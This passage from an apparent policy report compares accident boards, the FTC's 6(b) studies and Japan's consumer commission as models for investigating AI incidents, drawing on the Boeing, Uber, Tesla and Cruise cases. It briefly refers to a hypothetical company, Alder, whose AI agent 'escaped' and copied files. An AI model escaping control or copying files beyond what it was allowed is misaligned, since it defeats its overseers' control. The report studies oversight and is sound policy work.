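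The investigator in charge also names the "parties", the companies and agencies that will supply technical experts. The FAA is automatically a party to every aviation inquiry, and the NTSB chooses the rest. The experts join groups that each study one aspect of the accident under an NTSB chair. Every member signs the group's field notes and writes down any objection to them. Witnesses may bring one representative to an interview. The representative can be a lawyer but may not argue for the witness's employer, a rule that could help an engineer whose employer wants her to say little.

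Each group's factual report goes into a public docket, a file of evidence that anyone can read. The Washington docket had more than 19,000 pages, and the NTSB held a 33-hour public hearing over three days. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They may submit their own view of the cause. This also goes into the docket, where outsiders can compare it with the evidence.

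The Board's members, whom the President appoints, then meet in public to decide the probable cause. They did so on 27 January 2026 for the Washington collision, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). They attributed much of the responsibility to the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway and failed to deal with the risk of a collision. Controllers had also lost track of the situation under a heavy workload, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of errors in their altitude instruments. The Board made 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

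An inquiry normally takes 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before an inquiry ends, and in this case it did so within two months.

### The case for and against the party system

The FAA was a party to an inquiry that found it largely responsible for the accident. This is normal under the party system, because the organizations that know most about an accident often contributed to it.

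The NTSB has too few people to investigate accidents without help from the companies involved. It had 416 employees in September 2025 and handles more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It can't employ an expert on every engine and flight-control system, but the manufacturers already do. In 2000 the research organization RAND concluded that parties to an investigation "are uniquely able to provide essential information" about how companies design, build and operate aircraft, according to the encyclopedia article *National Transportation Safety Board*. Companies that take part also learn about a defect early enough to fix other aircraft before the final report.

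In return, parties may not withhold any relevant information. If a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the NTSB and hand over the findings, even if they contain legally privileged material. A party that breaks the rules can lose its place in the inquiry. Parties have some reason to avoid this because they see the evidence months before plaintiffs and journalists do. The NTSB can therefore exchange access for information without fining anyone.

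But early access is most valuable to a company that expects to be sued. Its engineers can influence which questions a group pursues, and their employer has a lot of money at stake. The NTSB bars lawyers and insurers from taking part, but the engineers still have a conflict of interest. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, an investigation by journalists, questioned the NTSB's independence because it relies on outside help. *Fly By* put the investigative staff at fewer than 100 for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. With so few people, the NTSB will often struggle to check what a manufacturer's experts tell it.

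The 1994 crash of USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, near Pittsburgh, which killed 132 people, illustrates both sides. Boeing argued that the evidence pointed to the pilots rather than a rudder fault. But in 1996 Boeing engineers reviewing test data found that a jammed valve could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command, and the company reported this. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that such a reversal had most likely caused the crash. Boeing disclosed a crucial fact but interpreted the evidence in its own favor, which is a good argument for letting companies help with the evidence but not the analysis.

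### Boeing and the missing door-plug records

A more recent Boeing case tested whether the NTSB could get a full account of events inside a factory. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that should have secured the plug, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

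Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby. Boeing's procedures required a record of this work. The investigators wanted that record and the names of the people on the door team.

On 6 March 2024 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told a Senate committee that Boeing had provided neither the names of the team members nor a record of the removal. Boeing then supplied the names of all 25 people on the team. It said that it had named some relevant employees early on and had received the request for the full list only recently. It also said that if nobody had documented the removal, there would be no documentation to share. A week later, Homendy wrote to senators that the NTSB still did not know who had done the work. Boeing had also recorded over the factory's security video.

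The dispute over the names was about cooperation, and public criticism evidently helped, since Boeing produced the full list soon after the hearing. The missing record was a different problem, because a subpoena cannot produce a document that nobody wrote. A duty to preserve evidence after an accident would not have saved the factory's video either, because the factory kept video for only 30 days and the footage was gone more than two months before the accident. Investigators therefore depend on rules about what companies must record, and even those rules can fail if staff ignore them, as happened at Boeing.

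The NTSB still established that the bolts were missing. Boeing gave it a photograph from a text message between employees, which showed the plug closed with no bolts in the three visible positions. Investigators also had the plug, which had landed in a Portland teacher's back garden. Boeing was slow to provide the names and its records were incomplete, but it supplied some of the most damaging evidence against itself.

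The NTSB punished Boeing only later, for what an executive told journalists about the accident at a briefing on 25 June 2024. Two days after the briefing, the NTSB said that Boeing had released non-public information and speculated about the cause. It also objected that Boeing had portrayed the inquiry as a hunt for the individual responsible. Boeing kept its status as a party but lost access to the information the inquiry produced. The NTSB announced that it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing in August and would not let it question other participants. Boeing apologized. The NTSB had gone further in 2018, when it removed Tesla from a crash inquiry because of Tesla's public statements.

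This rule makes sense because a company that briefs the press early can shape public opinion before anyone else has seen the evidence, and witnesses may adjust their memories to fit its version. But the public also hears less from the company until the docket opens, which is a real drawback for a government that relies on publicity.

### What happens to recommendations

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but it can make some recipients explain why they refuse. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must answer every recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for anything the department rejects. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The NTSB publishes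 the replies online.

This law does not cover companies. In Britain, everyone who receives a recommendation from the AAIB, including private firms, must reply within 90 days and give reasons if they take no action. A government that cannot impose sanctions could easily copy this rule, which would let companies refuse a recommendation but require them to do so in writing.

The NTSB grades each response to its recommendations. While a recommendation is open, its status might be "Acceptable Response" if the recipient has a satisfactory plan, or "Unacceptable Response" if it doesn't. The NTSB eventually closes the recommendation with a verdict such as "Acceptable Action", "Acceptable Alternate Action" or "Unacceptable Action". "Unacceptable Action" means that the recipient never took satisfactory action and the NTSB has stopped waiting for it.

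Recipients had adopted 73 percent of about 14,000 NTSB recommendations in whole or in part by 2014, according to the encyclopedia article. That is a high rate for nonbinding advice. But the NTSB itself judges which responses count as acceptable, and the rate does not measure how long recipients took or whether they accepted the most important recommendations. In September 2025 the NTSB still had 1,143 open recommendations, 454 of them on highway safety.

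The budget request also breaks down the year to September 2025 by recipient:

| Recipient | New recommendations | Closed as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 56 | 44 |
| State and local government | 14 | 10 |
| Private industry | 39 | 10 |
| Associations and labor unions | 27 | 11 |
| Foreign governments | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 138 | 79 |

Companies received 28 percent of the new recommendations but accounted for only 13 percent of those closed as acceptable. Companies may be slower to act than government agencies, or they may have received a smaller share of the recommendations in earlier years, when most of the closed ones were probably issued.

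In March 2025, after the Washington collision, the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route and restricting the use of two runways while helicopters were nearby. The government acted on this almost at once, and in January 2026 the FAA put the runway restrictions into a formal rule. But the NTSB had recommended 17 times since 2006 that the FAA require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The FAA had never done so, although a receiver and display cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000, according to the Eno Center. In an NTSB simulation, the equipment would have first warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

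The House responded to the collision with a bill called the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) released a letter saying that it could not support the bill as written. According to the NTSB's side-by-side comparison, the bill would not require ADS-B In for any airspace, while a Senate bill, the ROTOR Act, would require it wherever the NTSB wanted it. A month later the House committees published a revised text. The NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) said that this version would lead to actions that addressed its recommendations, and thanked the committees for accepting its help.

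A board with no power over Congress helped change a bill within weeks by publicly explaining what was wrong with it. But the board had unusual advantages. It had just published a very detailed investigation of a disaster that killed 67 people, and the victims' families were following the bill closely. The same advice had much less effect during the previous twenty years.

### The Chemical Safety Board

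The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has legal powers similar to the NTSB's, but its position is much less secure. Congress created it in 1990 to investigate accidents at chemical plants and refineries, and it began work in 1998. It can issue subpoenas but not fines, and its conclusions cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its budget is about $14 million a year, a tenth of the NTSB's.

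Some companies have accepted the US Chemical Safety Board's advice even when it was embarrassing. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the board urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety at its US refineries. BP did so, and the panel published a highly critical report in 2007.

Some companies have fought demands for evidence from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people. The company refused to comply fully with the CSB's subpoenas and argued that the board had no authority over the accident. A federal appeals court ruled for the CSB in 2014, and the board didn't finish its investigation until 2016.

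ExxonMobil also resisted the CSB's demands after a 2015 explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California. Debris had narrowly missed tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, and the CSB wanted to know what might have happened if it had hit them. ExxonMobil argued that this was outside the board's remit because no acid had escaped from the tanks. An appeals court upheld the CSB's demands in 2019, two years after the board published its final report. A law for AI incidents should therefore state clearly that investigators can examine near misses, or companies may spend years disputing it.

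The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed ending the CSB's funding, but Congress continued to fund it. In 2025 the White House again proposed closing the agency. A company has less reason to comply quickly with a subpoena if it thinks the agency investigating it may soon close.

Legal powers alone can't explain the difference between the two boards, since both can issue subpoenas and neither assigns blame. Aircraft manufacturers deal with the NTSB repeatedly and benefit from being parties to its inquiries, while a refinery owner may deal with the CSB once in a decade. The CSB is also younger and smaller, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor. Still, frontier AI developers, like aircraft manufacturers, would probably deal with the same investigators repeatedly.

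### The regulators and courts beside a board

Aviation companies also depend on a regulator that can stop them doing business. NTSB rules let the FAA collect evidence for enforcement during an inquiry, and allow the NTSB to share facts with the FAA. If an accident turns out to be a crime, the FBI or local police take the lead.

After the door-plug accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within a day and later barred Boeing from increasing 737 production. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations, including some related to the accident. Passengers also sued Boeing. When the NTSB restricted Boeing's access in June 2024, it also said it would give details of the press briefing to the Justice Department. Prosecutors there were already deciding how to respond to Boeing's breach of a 2021 agreement that had spared it a fraud trial over two earlier crashes.

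Boeing therefore had strong reasons to cooperate that did not come from the NTSB. If it had refused to explain the missing bolts, the FAA could have kept the aircraft grounded. This record doesn't show how open Boeing would have been with the NTSB alone. A country that set up a no-blame board for AI without a regulator alongside it would copy only part of the system that gets manufacturers to share information.

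Outside pressure can also make witnesses less willing to talk. In her March 2024 letter, Homendy wrote that she was increasingly worried that the focus on workers' names would discourage Boeing employees from giving the NTSB information. She had told her staff to use the agency's legal powers to protect the identities of the door team, whose names she had criticized Boeing a week earlier for not providing.

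## Inquiries by consumer agencies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can both investigate companies and take action against them. After the door-plug accident, those powers were split between one US agency that investigated Boeing and another that could fine it. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving its customers, but it can also order companies to explain how they do business, even when it doesn't allege that any of them has broken the law. This is called a 6(b) study, after the section of the FTC Act that allows it. During such a study, the FTC acts much like a government that can only investigate. It has begun two of these studies of AI companies since January 2024.

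### How a 6(b) study works

The FTC's commissioners first vote on whether to start a study. In September 2025 they voted 3-0 to question seven companies about companion chatbots, which talk to users like a friend or confidant. According to their *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* (2025), media reports suggested that some companies had released these chatbots without adequately checking the risks to children. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with the death of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but no single accident triggered the study.

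Each company then receives an order. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave the chatbot companies 45 days to respond to 23 numbered requests, many with several parts. Most requests covered the period since January 2022. An official who had prepared or supervised the response had to swear to it. In a cover letter, FTC secretary Tabor (2025) also asked each company to speak to FTC staff by 25 September about timing and format.

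Several of the requests would be useful after an AI incident. The FTC wanted details of every output that a company had linked to harm, including the date and the user's age group, and an explanation of which safety measures the company had considered and why it had rejected them. It also demanded all documents about concerns that employees had raised, including chat messages and files on personal devices used for work. If Alder received an order this broad, it would have to hand over any messages in which its test team worried about the February escape, even though the investigators didn't know about the escape.

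The FTC also required a company that couldn't answer a question fully to give what it had and explain what was missing. If someone else held the information, the company had 14 days to tell the FTC who. This partly addresses the problem Dye identified, that a company with something to hide can pass for one that doesn't know. A named official had to swear that the company didn't know, though the FTC may still have no way to check.

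The FTC encourages companies to propose narrower requests, and they can petition the commissioners to limit or cancel an order. If a company still refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the order, according to FTC (2025), an agency memo on its powers.

### Penalties for late and false answers

A company that misses the deadline gets a notice of default. If it still hasn't answered 30 days later, it owes a penalty for each further day. Congress set the penalty at $100, and adjustments for inflation have raised the maximum to $698, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). A company that ignored an order for a year would owe about $200,000. The maximum penalty for violating a final FTC order is $53,088 per violation.

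A large AI company could easily afford a penalty of $698 a day, so a court order is a more serious threat. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who disobeys one can go to prison for up to a year, and anyone who wilfully makes a false statement in a required report can go to prison for up to three years.

These are all penalties for non-cooperation. They are much harsher for lying than for delay, and they do little to deter answers that are true and on time but unhelpful. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to tell the truth, take its time and interpret each question narrowly, which would give investigators accurate information but not a candid account.

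### Enforcers can use the answers

The FTC can publish information from a study when doing so is in the public interest, but it can't publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It told the chatbot companies that it would report confidential information only in aggregate or without names. It also promised ten days' notice before disclosing any submission marked confidential. An FTC employee who leaks a company's information can go to prison for up to a year.

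These protections mostly keep the answers from competitors and the public. The U.S. Code allows the FTC to give confidential information to federal and state law enforcement agencies if they certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. The FTC can also send evidence of a crime to the Attorney General.

A consumer agency can also use what it learns from an inquiry in its own enforcement. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that the chatbot study would inform the agency's enforcement strategy. He said the companies' answers would help the agency understand what consumers expect, and so judge whether the companies' product claims were false. Meador wrote that the study had no specific law enforcement purpose, but that the FTC should act if later, targeted inquiries showed violations.

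The FTC keeps a company's secrets from the public but can share them with authorities that can punish the company. Accident boards, by contrast, publish detailed accounts of what a company did but restrict how courts can use some of the material. The FTC's approach is much more reassuring to a company worried mainly about competitors than to one that fears prosecution.

Suppose a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers although its own tests had shown serious problems. Those tests may support a deception case by the FTC, so the company has more to lose by disclosing them (D in the rule for when companies disclose). The order requires the tests anyway, and a company official who lies about them risks prison, so the company has good reason not to deny that they exist. But it has little reason to volunteer anything that the FTC forgot to request, or to explain which of 10,000 documents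 matters most.

The threat of enforcement can also encourage candour. In an ordinary FTC investigation, the same staff gather the facts and decide whether to recommend a case. According to a practitioner's article in Antitrust magazine (2017), persuading staff not to recommend a case is quicker and cheaper than fighting it later, and often requires a company to be forthcoming. This incentive is weaker in a 6(b) study because there is no case to avoid, though a company that expects one later might still want to earn the staff's trust. But the FTC did not offer the chatbot companies anything like the EPA's reduced penalties for self-reported violations.

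### Three studies and how long they took

| Study | Orders | Companies | Report | Time from orders to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and video streaming | December 2020 | 9 | 19 September 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
| AI partnerships | January 2024 | 5 | 17 January 2025 | Just under 1 year |
| Companion chatbots | September 2025 | 7 | Expected in 2027 | Almost 15 months so far |

The social media study covered nine companies, including Meta, YouTube, Snap and ByteDance, which owned TikTok. Another of the nine, Twitter, had changed its owner and name by the time the report came out. The report was based on the companies' responses to the FTC's orders, according to the law firm Hunton. The FTC's staff concluded that the companies had engaged in "vast surveillance" of users and that self-regulation was failing. The staff urged Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law, according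 to the law firm Mintz (2024). All the commissioners voted to publish the report, but two wrote dissenting statements.

The companies' answers about users' ages show the limits of compulsory questions. Several companies reported estimating ages with algorithms or other data analysis. Some said they could tell if a user was 13 or 14 but not if a user was under 13. Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called this result absurd and said that "if you never look, you'll never find it". Companies had an obvious reason not to look, because American privacy law gives online services extra duties when they know that a user is under 13.

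The answer may have been true. If so, heavier penalties for lying would not have produced a better one, because the companies had arranged not to have the information. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts this behaviour when firms must disclose whatever they know. Bedoya's statement also attributes the practice only to "several of the companies", so readers can't tell from it which ones to blame. An investigator that relies on publicity loses much of its influence if it can't name the company.

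The chatbot study may have the same weakness. The FTC asked for details of each output that the company itself had linked to harm, so a company that reviewed few conversations would have few harmful outputs to report. The FTC reduced this problem by also asking how each company looks for harm, how many complaints it gets and which monitoring methods it uses. A very short list of harmful outputs from a company with millions of users and thousands of complaints would look suspicious.

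The AI partnerships study was much quicker, partly because it was narrower. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The orders covered the agreements, the reasons for them and their effects on competition. Contracts are easier to collect than evidence of harm to millions of users, and a company cannot plausibly claim not to know what it signed. The staff report (FTC (2025)) came out less than a year later, three days before a new president took office, and the approaching change may also have hurried the staff.

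The FTC hasn't yet published findings from its chatbot study, for which it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The first public responses were friendly. OpenAI promised to engage "constructively" and Character.AI said it looked forward to collaborating, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*. In June 2026 Ferguson said that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving. His statement is better evidence of cooperation than the companies' own statements, but it gives little indication of whether their answers were complete. He made it about eight months after the original 45-day deadline, which suggests that the deadline mainly started a negotiation.

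Ferguson expected to publish the report in 2027, between 16 and 27 months after the orders. He said 6(b) studies usually take about five years. The FTC chose only a few companies because he did not want to describe an industry that had already changed. State lawmakers have not waited for the report. By June 2026, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had enacted rules on how chatbots interact with minors. The FTC also opened a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, before its report was due, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

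### Japan's Consumer Safety Investigation Commission

Japan's Consumer Safety Investigation Commission began work in October 2012 as part of the Consumer Affairs Agency. It investigates why products, buildings and services kill or injure consumers, without assigning blame. Japan's transport safety board handles aircraft, train and ship accidents. The commission has at most seven members, all part-time, who can call on outside experts. Anyone, including a victim's family, can ask it to investigate an accident without first persuading a ministry.

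Although the commission is small, Japan's Consumer Safety Act lets it demand reports, enter and inspect premises, question people, take objects as evidence and order people to preserve objects. People who obstruct an inspection or file a false report face a criminal fine. The commission can't punish anyone for the accident itself, and the Act provides that these powers are not for criminal investigations.

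The commission can make recommendations to the Prime Minister and send opinions to the ministers responsible for a product or service. The ministers can then change the rules or press companies to act. The commission therefore doesn't need to persuade a manufacturer that may have strong commercial reasons to refuse, but its advice can fail if a ministry is slow or unwilling to act.

One of its first cases was a lift accident from six years earlier. On 3 June 2006, a 16-year-old boy was leaving a lift with his bicycle in a public housing block in Tokyo when the lift rose with its doors open and crushed him. Schindler had made the lift, but another company was maintaining it. Police investigated, and prosecutors later put employees of both companies on trial. A panel at the infrastructure ministry also examined the accident and reported in 2009. The boy's mother campaigned for an independent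 body to investigate accidents like her son's.

The new commission reviewed the ministry's work, investigated further and published its report in August 2016. The coil that held the brake open had an electrical fault that weakened it, so the brake no longer released fully when the lift moved. The brake lining rubbed as the lift ran and wore down until the brake couldn't hold the lift still. The commission's advice to the infrastructure minister included fitting more existing lifts with a second safety device that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. Japan had required such devices in new lifts since 2009, but most older lifts did not have one.

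The inquiry found a specific physical cause and recommended a specific remedy, but it took nearly four years and finished ten years after the boy's death. In October 2012, as the commission was starting work, another Schindler lift killed a woman in Kanazawa. Such a delay would be even more damaging after an AI incident, because activity logs may be lost within a month, whereas police can keep a worn brake for years.

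The commission's remit would also exclude many AI incidents. It could plausibly examine a chatbot's role in a user's death, but it would have no obvious reason to investigate Alder, whose agent copied files without injuring anyone.

### Accident boards and consumer agencies compared

| Feature | Accident board (NTSB) | FTC 6(b) study | Japan's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident or serious incident | A vote by the commissioners | Accident reports, or a request from anyone |
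| Subject | Usually one event | A practice at several companies | One accident or several similar ones |
| Technical staff | Its own investigators and the companies' engineers | Lawyers, economists and technologists | Part-time members and outside experts |
| Compulsion | Subpoenas, entry and custody of wreckage | Sworn written answers, enforceable in court | Reports, entry and questioning, with criminal fines |
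| Secrecy | Public file of evidence | Confidential answers, reported in aggregate or without names | Published report |
| Later use of evidence | Damages suits can use the facts but not the board's conclusions | Law enforcement can use the answers | The commission's powers are not for criminal investigations |
| Speed | Normally 12 to 24 months | 1 year and 3 years 9 months for the two finished studies above | Nearly 4 years for the lift accident |
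| Output | Probable cause and recommendations | Staff report and policy advice | Findings of cause and advice to ministers |

The speeds in the table are for final reports, but after an AI incident the first few days matter more. The NTSB spends those days securing evidence, while the FTC sends questions and waits for answers. If the FTC had sent Alder an order on 12 March, the response would have been due on 26 April, more than three weeks after Alder's systems were due to delete the activity log for 3 March. The order should prompt Alder's lawyers to stop the deletion, but the FTC would be relying on them to do it in time.

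For a single AI failure, the accident board is therefore the better model. Investigators need to preserve the logs immediately, question the engineers and reconstruct the events in order. They also need enough technical skill to notice when an explanation doesn't fit the logs. The companies' own experts can help, as they do in NTSB inquiries. Limits on the later use of staff interviews would also help engineers speak openly, which matters because the cause may depend on what one of them thought an alert meant. A 6(b) order could get a written account from the company's lawyers, but they would have weeks to choose the wording.

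Even a detailed examination of one conversation between a chatbot and a teenager would not show a board how often such conversations happen. The board would also need figures from several companies, collected in the same way. Suppose one company has a million teenage users and gets 300 complaints a month about harm to teenagers, while another has 200,000 teenage users and gets 200 complaints. The second company gets fewer complaints, but its rate per user is more than three times as high. The FTC asked the chatbot companies for monthly complaints and monthly active users, both by age group, so it should be able to compare their complaint rates.

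Even these rates can be misleading, because a company that makes complaining easy will receive more complaints. The FTC asked how users can complain, which should help its staff interpret the numbers. It also ordered the companies to produce many of the complaints, with names removed, so staff can check whether a company has put serious complaints in harmless-sounding categories.

Anonymous reporting suits these inquiries better than investigations of major accidents. Lawmakers who want to know whether age checks work can learn a lot from combined figures, and companies may supply better data if competitors won't see it. But parents choosing a chatbot for their child need to see each company's figures.

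Some cases need both monthly figures and direct testing. If complaints about a chatbot suddenly double after an update, monthly figures could reveal the increase but not explain it. Someone would have to run the old and new versions with the same instructions and conversations to find out what had changed. The FTC can demand the company's own test results, but a 6(b) order doesn't let FTC staff run the test themselves.

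## Driving-software and cloud companies under investigation

The FTC can't rerun a company's software to find out what changed, but after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the companies that built the car ran that kind of test and the NTSB used the results. The NTSB, which has also investigated several Tesla crashes, could demand evidence from Uber and Tesla but could not fine them for a crash. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which questioned Microsoft about a major hack, could not demand evidence. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, left the most important fact out of its account even though its regulators could take away its permits.

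### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over if the software failed. The NTSB made Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department parties to its inquiry.

Uber supplied a "comprehensive dataset" on the trip and a playback of the sensor data, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators used both to reconstruct the software's decisions.

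| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
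| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision with a bicycle and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although its operators met them routinely. Uber had added the one-second pause to avoid hard braking at false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, not if it would only make the crash less severe.

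Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre found that a real car of the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber ran a simulation with its software from September 2018, six months after the crash, and found that it would have braked in time.

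Volvo's equipment also recorded the car's movements in the last seconds before the crash, separately from Uber's system, and the NTSB found that the two records agreed. Investigators could not use Volvo's records to confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so they still depended on Uber for that.

The operator's account was less consistent with the evidence. She said that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes. Police got records from streaming companies showing that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car had filmed her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving.

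Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but in 2020 they charged its safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The NTSB used interviews, policies and staff records to learn how Uber managed safety, which the sensors could not record. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Managers said they checked the in-car videos at random for phone use, but Uber could not document how often, because it recorded only the checks that found a violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's videos. They concluded that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to the crash.

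Five days before the crash, an Uber manager warned executives by email that test cars were often in accidents and that some operators were poorly trained. The public learned of the warning from journalists in December 2018.

Uber had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with the NTSB's powers. Police had the car, Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the company needed to earn trust elsewhere before it could resume. By December 2018 it had changed the software, put a second person back in each car and resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

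### Tesla's statements and silences

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's inquiry and then published its own account. The company said Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

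In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to a crash investigation for releasing information that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. Tesla lost its early view of the evidence, but the NTSB could still demand information from the company.

The NTSB's preliminary findings in June 2018 confirmed what Tesla had said about the last six seconds before the crash. They also showed that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, and that it had sped up from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three. What Tesla said publicly was accurate, but it left out facts that made Autopilot look worse. Milgrom's model predicts that an interested party will select facts this way when its audience can't see the rest.

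Tesla was also slow to respond to the NTSB's recommendations. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB made two recommendations in September 2017 to six carmakers whose cars could steer and control their own speed under a driver's supervision. It asked them to prevent drivers from using these systems on roads they weren't designed for, and to get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Five of the companies replied, but Tesla had not done so when the NTSB met to decide the cause of the Mountain View crash, 881 days after making the recommendations. In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the company still had not formally responded.

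Tesla did not have to reply, because US law requires only the Department of Transportation to respond to NTSB recommendations. Publicity also put less pressure on Tesla than it could have. In its 2019 report on the Uber crash, the NTSB listed the overall status of its recommendation on inattentive drivers as "Open–Acceptable Response" and noted that most manufacturers had replied with plans. Readers could not tell that one of the six manufacturers had ignored the recommendation. A government that relies on publicity should grade each company separately and put the grades where people will see them.

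The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), got further. It can order recalls, and it began investigating Autopilot in 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers, although it disagreed with the regulator's analysis. A few months later, the regulator opened another inquiry into whether the new warnings worked. The threat of an order therefore changed Tesla's product when advice had not, but this is evidence about compliance, and we can infer little from it about candour.

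In the latest case, on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The NTSB announced its inquiry two days later, and Tesla did not immediately comment on it, according to Transport Topics (2026).

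The evidence so far supports Elluswamy's post. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on 15 July, data from the car confirmed that the driver had pressed the accelerator pedal to 100 percent. The driver was also partly right, because the software had been engaged before the override. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, reported the findings under a headline that attributed the steering to a person. That goes further than the evidence, because the preliminary findings cover the accelerator but not who or what was steering. As of July, the NTSB had not determined the cause of the crash.

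Tesla was quick to speak when the data favoured it, so by the logic of unraveling, outsiders should be suspicious when it stays quiet after a crash. But silence is much less informative when a company is a party to an NTSB investigation, because the NTSB limits what parties may say in public and even a company with good news may stay quiet.

### Cruise and the regulators that could punish it

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

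Three regulators had strong powers over Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend Cruise's driverless permits immediately. The state's Public Utilities Commission could fine the company and stop it from carrying passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could impose fines and order recalls, and since 2021 it had required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles.

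Cruise staff met officials the next day. They planned to play a video of the whole event without describing the dragging themselves. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It got the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA and its statements to journalists.

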